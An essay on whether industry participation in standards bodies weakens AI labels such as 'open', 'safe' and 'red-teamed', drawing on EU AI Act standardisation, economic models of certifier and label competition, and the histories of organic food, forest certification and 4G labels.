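# Does Industry Involvement in Standard-Setting Weaken AI Terms Such as "Open", "Safe" and "Red-Teamed"?

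## Who defines these words, and what counts as dilution

AI companies describe their products with words such as "open", "safe", "red-teamed" and "aligned". Standards committees, associations and expert panels have defined some of these words, and developers decide for themselves what the others mean. Companies that sell AI often help write the definitions, partly because they know the technology and partly because they will have to follow the definitions. Critics suspect them of loosening the words until their own products qualify. Defenders of their involvement reply that definitions written without companies would be wrong or unusable.

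The wording matters because buyers usually can't check the quality it describes. Suppose a firm buys a system that ranks job applications, and the seller describes it as red-teamed, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make it fail or cause harm. Within a week the firm will know whether the system is fast and whether its rankings look sensible, but not whether the testing was a month's work by specialists or an afternoon's work by two employees, or whether the seller fixed the problems they found. Discrimination is especially hard for the firm to spot, since it may only show up across thousands of applicants. So the firm relies on the term "red-teamed", which is about as informative as its definition and the checks that the seller met it.

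Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, describes certification as one of the main reasons a company might adopt a safety or ethics standard, because it gives the company something to show customers. In some industries, a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to certify. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to be less common in AI, where developers sell the same model into many sectors and no single buyer has that much influence.

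### The bodies that write definitions

The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit, is the sole owner of the Open Source Definition for software, which it has maintained since 1998. In 2024 it added an Open Source AI Definition. It has no trademark on the phrase "open source", so it can do little beyond objecting when companies misuse it.

Formal standards committees have countries as members. ISO/IEC SC 42 is the joint AI committee of the two largest international standards organisations, and its standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI vocabulary. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, counted 51 participating and 26 observing members in November 2025, with 82 AI standards published or in preparation. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. ISO also lists outside organisations as liaisons, including Consumers International and the European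 Trade Union Confederation, which can contribute but cannot vote in formal ballots.

The European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts take part through their national standards bodies. Of the 40 projects that Hennessy and Mügge found there, 31 were meant to support the EU's AI Act. Campaigners and the European Commission disagree about how far large technology companies dominate the committee.

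Government institutes write guidance rather than formal standards. The main one in the United States is NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency, which published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, tests models and works with developers on evaluation methods.

Companies have the most direct control over industry associations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes technical reports on how developers manage the risks of their most capable models. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions with a scoring method. A benchmark can in effect define a word, because once buyers accept a safety benchmark, "safe" starts to mean a good score on it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that documents from such groups, and from government institutes,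 often serve the same purpose as formal standards, which is one reason few companies adopt the formal ones.

Independent experts write the text of an expert-chaired code. The Commission appointed independent chairs for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, and they revised the text after comments from model providers, academics and civil society groups. Companies could lobby the chairs but had no vote. The Commission published a second code in June 2026, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes as a voluntary set of practical steps.

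No organization has comparable control over the meaning of "red-teamed" or "aligned". The developer usually provides the working definition in the documents it releases with a model.

### From proposal to vote

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Consensus means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance after the committee has tried to reconcile the views, so it doesn't require unanimity. This favours organisations that can send staff to every meeting for three years, because one that sends a volunteer twice a year mostly can't sustain an objection.

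At ISO, someone proposes a project and the committee's national members vote on whether to start it. A working group of experts then drafts the text and the committee comments on it, usually more than once. National bodies circulate a later draft for public comment and vote on it. Under the ISO/IEC rules, that draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

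European standards follow a similar path, but when a standard supports an EU law, the Commission requests it and later decides whether the result is good enough. The first standard to complete this process under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its development and monitoring of an AI system in order. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for a set of standards in May 2023, and that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. A draft of EN 18286 is dated October 2025. National members approved the final version in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and it was published in July. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according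 to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation.

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, partly because the standards were not ready. Whoever controls the pace of a standards committee therefore has some control over when the rules take effect, whatever the standards end up saying.

### What legal force each text has

The citation in October was the legally important step because a provider that follows a harmonised standard cited by the Commission benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authority, which has to show that the product does not conform. A weak definition in a cited standard would therefore give the provider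 a legal defence as well as mislead buyers.

A harmonised standard is one that a European body has written at the Commission's request, and following it creates a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this one of the most widely misunderstood concepts in the field. EN 18286 had not yet been cited in July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presented it as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity. It could not give providers the presumption until three months later. Even now it helps only with the duties it covers, so a provider that follows it still has to show separately that its system is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. Providers may also ignore harmonised standards and work from the law directly.

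An ordinary ISO/IEC standard has no legal force unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC may adopt international standards as European ones, with or without changes, and Hennessy and Mügge found about 20 SC 42 projects that overlap with JTC 21's programme. The European Commission can refuse to give such a standard legal effect. In February 2026 it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and explained why it had turned down ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission considered the standard's overall aim and understanding of "risk" fundamentally different from the AI Act's.

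A code of practice gives no presumption of conformity either. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the AI Act lets the Commission approve a code through a binding implementing act. The code is the main text available for general-purpose models, including those behind the largest chatbots, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. Guidance from NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons or the Open Source Initiative is binding only if a law, contract or purchasing rule refers to it.

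### Four tests for dilution

Dilution is a change in a term's definition, or in how someone checks it, that lets in products the term's stated purpose would exclude. There are four ways to look for it:

1. The text weakens between drafts.
2. The text is weaker than a comparable one written without industry.
3. The text admits products that its stated purpose would exclude.
4. The checks are weaker than the wording.

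Comparing drafts gives the most concrete evidence when the drafts are available. For European standards, CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate in the work, so the public first sees a text at the enquiry stage, after much of the bargaining is over. Readers may still have to pay for it. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, though its Greek counterpart has put a copy online. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration but called for more openness. Comparing drafts also misses anything that was never written down, such as a requirement that may have been left out of the first draft because everyone expected a company to block it.

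A comparison with a text written without industry involvement avoids that problem, but two texts rarely serve the same purpose. A short statement of principles can be strict in ways that a manual for engineers can't.

Dilution most nearly means that a definition admits the wrong products. In the hiring example, suppose a definition of "tested for bias" exists to protect job applicants, but a seller can satisfy it by testing only English-language applications. A firm recruiting in Warsaw could then buy a qualifying product that nobody had tested on applications like the ones it receives. Judging which products are wrong requires a stated purpose that people agree on, and often they don't agree. Hennessy and Mügge point out that how much bias may remain in a system is an ethical question, on which a technical committee has no special authority.

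Weak checks are easy to overlook because a definition can still sound strict. It might require thorough adversarial testing but accept the developer's signature as proof. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards addresses part of this problem: requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. These criteria leave open who runs the tests. A company can run a reproducible test on its own product and publish only the flattering results, so third-party verification, a check by someone other than the company making the claim, also matters.

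### When a weaker text is the better one

A change that looks like dilution can still be right. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's purpose. The requirement clearly became weaker, but nobody has a large dataset without errors, and when everyone breaks a rule, regulators have to choose whom to punish. The new phrase also makes it easier for careless providers to excuse bad data, and how much easier depends on the standards that spell it out.

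If one supplier already met the stricter version of a requirement, the objection to it was about cost rather than impossibility, though cost may still be a good reason to object. The replacement wording also matters, because a narrower requirement that an outsider can check may protect buyers better than a sweeping one that nobody can check.

Industry is not responsible for every change. The Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. Some later differences between drafts will be responses to those comments. The Commission also defends the companies' role, arguing that turning legal duties into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience and that companies are the main users of the standards.

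The deeper difficulty is that nobody sees the text a different committee would have written. Ideally, two committees would get the same brief, one with companies and one without. The Commission's own expert groups already work under rules close to the second arrangement, since their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected applying those rules to JTC 21 because they would shut out the companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise. The rules may well have that effect, but without them the comparison text will not get written.

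The strictness of a written definition does not settle whether industry involvement weakened the term. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees say adoption of international AI standards is already low, and a demanding definition that companies ignore could leave buyers worse off than a modest one in wide use. Researchers therefore rely on indirect comparisons, such as with earlier drafts, rival definitions and the histories of older labels, and have to argue in each case that the companies' involvement explains the difference.

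### Misuse of a sound definition

Dilution happens in the process of defining or checking a term. A company can also leave the definition alone and use the word for a product that doesn't meet it. A familiar example is openwashing, which means calling a model open while withholding things people expect of an open model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of a model with open weights, but the developer may still keep the training data secret or forbid some uses. If the relevant definition requires more than the weights, advertising such a model as open is false, but the definition itself has not been diluted.

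Certificates can be misused in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that holds a certificate for it and then advertises a particular model as "certified safe" has misused a sound standard. Enforcement by the owner of the term or a consumer protection authority would help, but making the standard stricter would not. Dilution needs a different remedy, because even perfect enforcement of a diluted definition will let the wrong products through.

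Misuse of a term can lead to dilution. When enough companies call their models "open" without meeting a definition, the body that maintains the definition comes under pressure to accept how people now use the word. If it rewrites the definition to fit products already on sale, the misuse has led to dilution, even if no company sat on the drafting committee.

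## What economic models predict

A company that wants to call its product "safe" or "open" can often choose whose definition to meet. Economists have modelled such choices since the mid-2000s, mostly for technical standards and environmental labels rather than AI. In their models, picking a lenient judge doesn't mislead buyers as long as they know how lenient the judge is. Buyers often don't know this, and much of this section covers the consequences.

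### Choosing a certifier

"Forum shopping" is a legal term for picking the court most likely to rule in your favour. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describe a three-stage game. First, a sponsor, the party promoting a product or standard, picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they favour sponsors over users. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes after demanding changes to its price or design. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it.

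Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a few lines of algebra. A user who adopts the product gains *a* + *b* + *c*, where:

- *a* is the attractiveness everyone can see, including how the product compares with its rivals
- *b* is hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know
- *c* is the value of any concessions to users, such as free use of the sponsor's patents

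Users adopt the product if they expect the total to be at least zero, the value assigned to their next best option. The certifier discovers *b* and endorses the product if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with an *α* of 0 cares only about users, and one with an *α* of 1 gives users and the sponsor equal weight. The higher *α* is, the worse a product can be for users and still pass.

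Users can't see *b*, but they know *α*, so they can work out the lowest quality the certifier would accept and hence the average quality of what it endorses. This limits how friendly a certifier the sponsor can use. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but users trust its endorsement more. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) write in *Certifying New Technologies* that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

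Suppose, for illustration, that hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers will buy labelled products only if their quality averages at least 60. With no bar, the average is 50, so nobody buys. With a bar at 20, 80% of products pass and their average is exactly 60, so this is the lowest credible bar. If the price is fixed, the sponsor has no reason to set a higher bar, because a bar at 30 would exclude another tenth of products without attracting more buyers.

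Half of the labelled products now fall short of 60. Buyers know this and accept it, because the better half makes up the difference.

If the sponsor has a strong brand, buyers might accept an average of 55. The bar then falls from 20 to 10, and 90% of products pass. The bar falls twice as far as the average buyers accept, because moving the bar shifts the average of passing products by only half as much. The certifier is also friendlier in the model's sense, since it passes products up to 45 points below the average buyers accept, compared with 40 before.

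Sponsors of attractive products can also make fewer concessions. A concession might lower the average that buyers demand by five points and cost the sponsor an eighth of its profit on each product. If buyers start out demanding 70, the concession lowers the bar from 40 to 30 and raises the share of products that pass from 60% to 70%. Sales grow by a sixth, which more than covers the cost. If the products are more attractive and buyers start out demanding only 60, the share rises from 80% to 90%. Sales then grow by only an eighth, and the sponsor ends up slightly worse off than without the concession.

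### Why a friendly certifier need not do harm

In the example with a bar at 20, buyers gain nothing over their next best option. A bar at 60 would give them an average of 80, but only 40% of products would pass and the sponsor would lose half its sales. The best bar overall depends on how much each sale is worth to the sponsor. If a sale is worth 40 points, every product above 20 creates more total value than the buyer's next best option, so 20 is the best bar. If a sale is worth 10 points, the best bar is 50 and the sponsor's bar is far too low.

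A sponsor that can set its own price has a reason to avoid a lax bar, because a stricter one raises average quality and therefore what buyers will pay. Chiao and colleagues report that a sponsor who charges a positive royalty picks a certifier that weighs the sponsor's and users' interests equally (*α* = 1). A sponsor whose best royalty is zero picks one at least as friendly to users. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive standards makes society worse off.

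I would not lean on that conclusion very hard for AI, and the reason is who counts.

Welfare in the model means the welfare of the sponsor and the users. For a system that ranks job applications, the user is the employer, so the applicants' welfare is left out. A standard that suits both the developer and the employer could still be too low for the applicants.

The model also assumes a wide choice of certifiers. Chiao and colleagues show that when there are only a few, the link between a certifier's friendliness to sponsors and the concessions it demands can reverse. A sponsor-friendly certifier may then have to demand large concessions, because users would not otherwise trust the weak products it attracts. Few bodies define any given AI term, so the simple prediction may not hold for these terms.

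### When buyers cannot see the bar

Suppose buyers believe the bar is at 20 and the certifier quietly drops it to 0. Every product passes, sales rise by a quarter, and average quality falls to 50, so buyers unknowingly lose ten points on the average purchase. If they suspect this, they stop buying, and even a product with a quality of 95 loses its market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar risk for advanced AI, where responsible developers spend more on safety but less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply.

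Genuine uncertainty about where the bar is also does harm. Suppose buyers think it is equally likely to be at 0 or at 40. The midpoint is still 20, but more products pass an easy bar than a hard one, so seeing a label makes buyers think the bar is probably at 0. They now expect labelled products to average only 57.5, so they refuse to buy. If the bar was in fact at 40, they have turned down products that average 70.

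*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) gives a general model of how uncertainty about a label's standard affects what buyers learn from it. In the basic case, where quality and the standard are both evenly distributed, a label removes half of buyers' uncertainty about quality (measured by the average squared error of their estimates) if they know the standard, but only a third if they don't. Labels are least helpful for products with bad reputations, whose sellers need them most, because buyers who see a label on such a product conclude that it must be easy to get. Disreputable firms therefore want the labels that reputable firms use, but once they adopt a label, reputable firms have a reason to drop it.

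Adding more labels makes this worse. If buyers can't tell which labels are hard to earn, they can conclude from any label only that the product met the easiest standard. Even a single label can be much harder to earn for some products than for others. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a newspaper report that 11% of light fixtures qualified for the US Energy Star label, compared with 89% of televisions. They think their model fits consumer goods better than trade between businesses, because business buyers have strong reasons to find out what a standard requires. A bank buying an AI system might well find out, but a small firm buying a hiring tool probably won't.

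Sellers can also hide failed attempts. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models sellers who may apply to a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one if it rejects them. In the model, certifiers keep rejections quiet because publishing them would drive sellers away. This has happened in credit rating, where issuers could pay a "break-up fee" to an agency whose proposed rating then went unpublished. An AI developer could similarly hire three outside testing teams and publish only the most favorable report.

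Sellers as a group may profit from unreliable certification. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), noise in certification makes rival products look more alike, which pushes prices down, but it also leaves buyers with different beliefs about quality, which can weaken price competition and raise profits.

### When a label brings legal protection

Buyers' scepticism matters less if the law rewards a certificate directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by competing private bodies. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Competition between the bodies is meant to restrain compliance costs and let them experiment.

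In Lerner and Tirole's terms, such a certificate is valuable even if no buyer believes it. In the numerical example, pressure from buyers would then no longer keep the bar from falling from 20 towards 0. The proposal relies instead on a government commission that licenses the private bodies, so the result depends on how strict the commission is. The presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act creates a similar incentive, with the European Commission as the check.

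According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 created a pilot in which independent organisations assess AI systems against objectives that the state defines. Developers may still look for a lenient assessor, but they can't choose easier objectives.

### Competing industry and NGO labels

Lerner and Tirole take the range of certifiers as given. Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), let the labelling organisations choose how strict their standards are. An NGO wants the largest total environmental improvement, which is the strictness of its standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it. An industry association wants the highest total profit. Improvement costs some firms more than others, and buyers pay more for greener products but can't identify them without a label.

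Under fairly general assumptions about costs, if only one label exists, it is stricter when an NGO sets it than when the industry does. *Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities in Oligopolistic Markets* uses a different model and finds a related ranking, in which a for-profit certifier sets the lowest standard, a public certifier a higher one, and an NGO the highest.

Fischer and Lyon then add the second label. The table gives their results when firms' costs are evenly spread. Total improvement is calculated from their figures.

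| Labels available | NGO standard | Firms meeting it | Industry standard | Firms meeting it | Total improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NGO only | 9.00 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.00 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

The industry label gets weaker when it competes with a strict NGO label, because the NGO label attracts the firms that can improve most cheaply. Those firms gained most from a demanding industry standard, and the remaining firms prefer an easier one. In this case, the industry label does exactly as much good as harm. The NGO label loses nearly half its firms, but many firms that would have done nothing now do a little.

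Whether a second label helps or harms the environment depends on how the cost of improving varies among firms. It tends to harm when most firms can improve cheaply and only a few can't, because the NGO label alone would have achieved most of the possible improvement. It tends to help when most firms face high costs and a few specialists face low ones. The NGO then has to choose between a strict standard for the few and a loose one for the many, and an industry label can serve the firms that the NGO's standard leaves out. A wide spread of costs also favours having two labels, since they compete less for the same firms.

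The effect of an industry label also depends on how much buyers will pay for improvements. In one simulation, buyers paid a high premium even for small improvements. Once an industry label appeared, the NGO label's share fell from 80% of firms to 20%, and total improvement fell sharply. When the premium rose more steadily with quality, the NGO label's share still fell, from 16% to 5%, but total improvement rose.

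A second label raises industry profits in every case, so total welfare can increase even when the environment suffers. Fischer and Lyon also assume that buyers understand both labels perfectly, which is optimistic given the results on label confusion. In the model from their later paper, *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (2016), competition between labels with several levels, such as silver and gold, always protects the environment less than the NGO would alone.

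### Concentrated interests and strict incumbents

None of these models depends on a company taking over a standards body, which is the subject of capture theory. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

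If a looser definition of "red-teamed" saved three developers €10 million each and cost 100,000 buyers €500 each, buyers would lose €50 million in total and developers would gain only €30 million. But each developer could easily justify paying someone to attend every committee meeting for years, while no buyer would do that to save €500. Consensus rules strengthen the developers' position because they reward steady attendance.

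A common counterargument is that some companies want strict definitions. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly loses money when careless competitors can use the same word. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider gains from making its AI model safer because the businesses that build on it face safety-related costs and will pay higher access fees. Competition among those businesses generally leads to more safety investment. Such a developer has good reason to want a definition that makes its extra effort visible.

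A firm can also use a strict standard to hurt competitors, a strategy that Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". If a required test costs €2 million per model, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning €1 billion and 40% for one earning €5 million. The large developer might support such a test even if it did not improve safety.

Similarly, in Fischer and Lyon's model, an industry label stricter than the NGO's would raise profits for low-cost firms and cut them for some firms in the middle. Fischer and Lyon knew of no real case where the industry label was stricter, which suggests that associations usually side with their average member. Individual companies may still push for a stricter label.

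The reply weakens the claim that industry involvement always loosens definitions, but strict definitions can also serve industry. Stigler expected powerful industries to seek barriers against new entrants. A captured definition could therefore require extensive paperwork, which large companies can afford, while being lenient about test results that might keep their own products off the market.

### Predictions that evidence can test

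The models lead to several predictions:

- Sponsors of attractive products should choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions, with a weaker pattern where there are few certifiers. Chiao and colleagues tested this on standards bodies.
- Industry labels should be weaker than NGO labels for the same product, and should loosen further when a strict NGO label appears. Forest labels are the obvious place to look. A gap between the two labels is not enough to show capture, since Fischer and Lyon predict one without it.
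- Where buyers can't tell labels apart, each new label should make the existing ones less informative, and reputable firms should leave labels that disreputable firms adopt.
- If capture is at work, definitions should move towards the positions of the organisations with the most people in the room, especially on requirements that would cost those organisations a lot.
- If companies are trying to raise rivals' costs, large developers should support expensive requirements that they already meet, and smaller ones should oppose them.
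- Where a certificate brings legal protection, developers should choose the most lenient body available even if buyers distrust it, unless a public authority enforces a minimum.

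## Histories of older labels

Some disputes over the definition of a commercial term are old enough that their outcome is clear, including those over organic food, certified timber, "4G" phone networks, the "Do Not Track" browser setting and "light" cigarettes. Companies had a large part in all five, but they did not always weaken the definition. Organic farmers and food companies demanded a stricter definition than the government had drafted, and the timber industry's own label got tougher for at least two decades.

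### Organic food: the government's draft and the protest

In the 1980s, dozens of private and state bodies certified US food as organic, each to its own standard. The industry's trade association tried to write a single voluntary standard, failed to get agreement and asked Congress for a mandatory one, according to the US Department of Agriculture's first draft of the federal rules, *National Organic Program* (1997). The Organic Foods Production Act, which Congress passed in 1990, required producers to grow and handle organic food without synthetic substances, apart from exceptions on a National List.

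The Act also set up an advisory board to develop that list. It had seats for four farmers, two processors, a retailer, a certifier, a scientist, three environmentalists and three consumer representatives. Consumers Union pointed out in its comments on the draft that the board could add a synthetic substance only by a two-thirds vote. With all 15 members voting, that meant ten votes, so the nine members from outside the environmental and consumer groups needed at least one vote from those groups to add a substance.

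USDA's 1997 draft listed some synthetics that the board had not recommended. It also left open whether organic producers could use genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge, all of which the board had rejected. Newspapers often reported that the draft allowed these methods, but Macher (1998) explained in *Questions and Answers about the National Organic Program Proposed Rule* that USDA had taken no position on genetic engineering or irradiation and was asking the public for its views.

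The public sent 275,603 comments, the most USDA had ever received on a proposed rule. Many came from organised campaigns. When USDA had received just over 100,000, the Los Angeles Times reported that about 70,000 were form letters, including 34,000 from customers of a phone company that gave money to social causes. Natural food chains handed out pamphlets to shoppers.

White House papers from the spring of 1998 show that the Office of Management and Budget resisted tightening the draft organic rule. *USDA's Proposed Organic Rule* (Kagan and Katzen, 1998), a memo to the president's chief of staff, describes the office's objections. Its officials argued that shoppers would take "organic" to mean "safer" without any evidence for it, and that irradiation might make food safer. They wanted a disclaimer on the label, or at least no early promise to ban the disputed methods. In a memo in the same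 file, the agriculture secretary added that the budget office generally favoured flexible performance standards, while the organic industry wanted detailed, prescriptive rules. Editorials blamed agribusiness for the loose draft but offered little evidence. They may be right, since the 1998 papers don't establish who shaped the draft in 1997.

The protesters won when USDA's second draft, *National Organic Program* (2000), published that March, banned all three methods and removed every permitted substance that the board had not recommended. The department conceded that no current scientific evidence showed unacceptable risks from the methods, but it banned them because "organic" was a marketing term and consumers clearly expected it to exclude them. After another 40,774 comments, the department published the final rule, also titled *National Organic Program* (2000), in December. The final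 rule followed the board's wording more closely in defining the banned genetic methods, and it raised the minimum organic content for the phrase "made with organic ingredients" to 70%, from 50% in both drafts.

The definition of "organic" got stricter between 1997 and 2000, and most of the organic industry pushed for the change. This fits the argument that firms already meeting a demanding standard want to keep others from using the word without meeting it. Organic growers had built their businesses on strict practices, and large conventional food companies had begun to take an interest in the market, so "industry" here meant two groups with opposed interests.

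### Organic food: the dispute over synthetics

The final rule still let processors use 38 synthetic substances in food labelled organic. Arthur Harvey, who grew organic blueberries and worked as an organic inspector, thought this violated the 1990 Act. He sued in 2002, at first without a lawyer. He claimed that nine provisions of the rule were inconsistent with the Act and diluted its standards (Schwarzer 2005, *Harvey v. Veneman*).

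A district court rejected all nine claims, but the appeals court sided with him on three. Viña (2005), in *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program*, a legal analysis for Congress, sets out what the court decided:

- The Act barred synthetic substances in processing, so USDA had no authority to allow the 38.
- Dairy cows had to eat organic feed for a full year before a farmer could sell their milk as organic. USDA had allowed herds that were converting to organic production to eat 20% non-organic feed for the first nine months.
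- A non-organic farm ingredient needed its own review before processors could use it, even if nobody sold an organic version.

Congress amended the Act before the end of the year. It inserted "not appearing on the National List" into the ban on synthetic ingredients and deleted a clause that had kept synthetics used in processing off that list. The Organic Trade Association had proposed the language, according to New Hope Network (2008). Legislators added it to a spending bill in conference, where a few members of both chambers reconcile their versions, so there was no public comment period.

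Cooperative Grocer's *An Open Letter* (2005), signed by more than 200 organisations and individuals, accused the association of acting without consulting its own members and with money from a few large companies. The letter also reported over 320,000 calls and messages to Congress against the amendment.

The companies had a serious argument too. *Congress Restores National Organic Program Provisions*, by IDFA, a dairy trade group in the lobbying coalition, cites an estimate that more than 90% of multi-ingredient organic foods would have lost their organic labelling. The ruling would have blocked ordinary additions such as carbon dioxide, vitamins and minerals. The figure somewhat overstates the harm, though. Viña notes that the court left synthetics legal in products labelled "made with organic" ingredients, so some manufacturers could have kept their recipes and moved to the weaker label.

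Harvey went back to court and lost. He argued that the new words covered "ingredients" but not "processing aids", substances that a manufacturer removes or that remain only in traces. Selya (2007), in *Harvey v. Johanns*, rejected this reading because Congress had obviously meant to restore the old regulations. The Organic Trade Association filed a brief supporting the government.

Whether this diluted the label depends on which texts one compares. The Act became weaker, since the 1990 version barred synthetics in processing and the 2005 version allowed them. But the food sold as organic hardly changed, because USDA's rule had already permitted the same 38 substances. The dairy feed requirements became stricter than the old rule, because converting herds could no longer eat 20% conventional feed, though they could eat crops from the farm's own land in its third year of organic management.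 Critics worried mainly about later additions, because the new text didn't restrict the types of synthetics that USDA could consider for processing. High Country News' *Congress loosens organic standards* warned that the number of permitted synthetics could "skyrocket".

The two protests were about the same size, but only the 1998 one succeeded. In 1998 USDA had invited comments and had to respond to them before it could finish the rule. The legislators who inserted the 2005 amendment had no such duty. By 2005 the trade association had also changed sides, because its larger members now sold processed food that depended on the synthetics. Two episodes can't show which difference mattered more.

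### Forest labels

No US law defines sustainably managed timber. Environmental groups, including the World Wildlife Fund, helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify forests and the wood from them. Businesses, environmental groups and social groups each hold a third of its votes, and changing its principles requires a two-thirds majority. Companies therefore help write the standard but can't pass changes to it on their own.

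The US timber and paper industry soon created a competitor. Sampson's *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program* describes the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a voluntary code that the American Forest & Paper Association launched for its members in 1995. Its principles took up less than a page and were followed by three pages of suggested measures. Companies didn't have to hire outside auditors or publish their results, and no environmental group or union helped draft the code.

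In late 1996, BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported criticism that the scheme lacked independent certification. According to FPAC's *SFI*, a page from the Canadian forest industry's association, the scheme introduced third-party audits in 1998 and revised its code five times between 1998 and 2002. Buyers gave it a reason to make these changes. Campaigners were pressing retailers to stop selling wood from old forests, and a code that nobody checked would have been of little use to a retailer facing protests outside its stores. In 1999, Home Depot promised to give preference to certified wood.

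The industry scheme also grew faster. By 2002, third parties had certified more than 34 million hectares under it in the United States and Canada, about five times the FSC's certified area there in 2003.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether competition was making the two schemes stricter or laxer. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) argue in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that much of this disagreement came from different ideas of strictness. They separated three things that earlier studies often combined: how many issues a standard covers, how many of those issues it makes specific demands on, and how tough those demands are. They then compared the two US standards on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016.

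The range of issues each scheme covered hardly changed. Both added specific requirements, but the FSC added more, so the gap between them widened. The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while some of SFI's may have benefited them. On Indigenous peoples' rights, for example, the FSC required free, prior and informed consent, whereas SFI asked for a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights. A buyer who only counted the topics each scheme covered would miss this difference.

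Judge-Lord and colleagues compared only written requirements, so their results can't show whether one scheme's auditors were stricter than the other's. In *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022), published after SFI's next revision, the environmental group Sierra Club still considered the FSC superior but admitted that it had imperfections.

The case supports the prediction that an industry label will be weaker than an NGO's. It fits less well with the prediction in *Competing Environmental Labels*, the 2014 model, that an industry label becomes less strict when a strict NGO label appears. However, that means less strict than the label the industry would choose if it had no competitor. The FSC already existed when SFI began, so nobody knows how strict SFI would have been on its own. The model also leaves out campaigners who can embarrass a retailer into rejecting the weaker label, and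 their pressure may explain most of what happened here.

### 4G

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the world's radio standards. Its members are governments, and phone companies and equipment makers work in its technical groups. For the generation of networks after 3G, the ITU set requirements under the name "IMT-Advanced". The best-known targets were speeds of about 1 gigabit per second for people standing still or walking and 100 megabits per second for people in fast vehicles.

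In October 2010 the ITU announced that two technologies, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced, had qualified, and it called them true 4G. No phone company was selling service on either, but US companies were already using the 4G label for other technologies. Sprint advertised WiMAX as 4G, and T-Mobile did the same with HSPA+, an upgraded 3G technology. T-Mobile's HSPA+ network then had a theoretical peak of 21 megabits per second. Verizon was about to launch ordinary LTE, the predecessor of LTE-Advanced.

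On 6 December the ITU relaxed its position, describing "4G" in a press release as an undefined term that could also apply to LTE, WiMAX and other evolved 3G technologies that performed substantially better than the first 3G networks. It did not specify how much better they had to be. A month later AT&T began calling its own HSPA+ network 4G. The press release gave no reason for the change, so the suspicion that phone companies asked for it rests on the timing and on who benefited.

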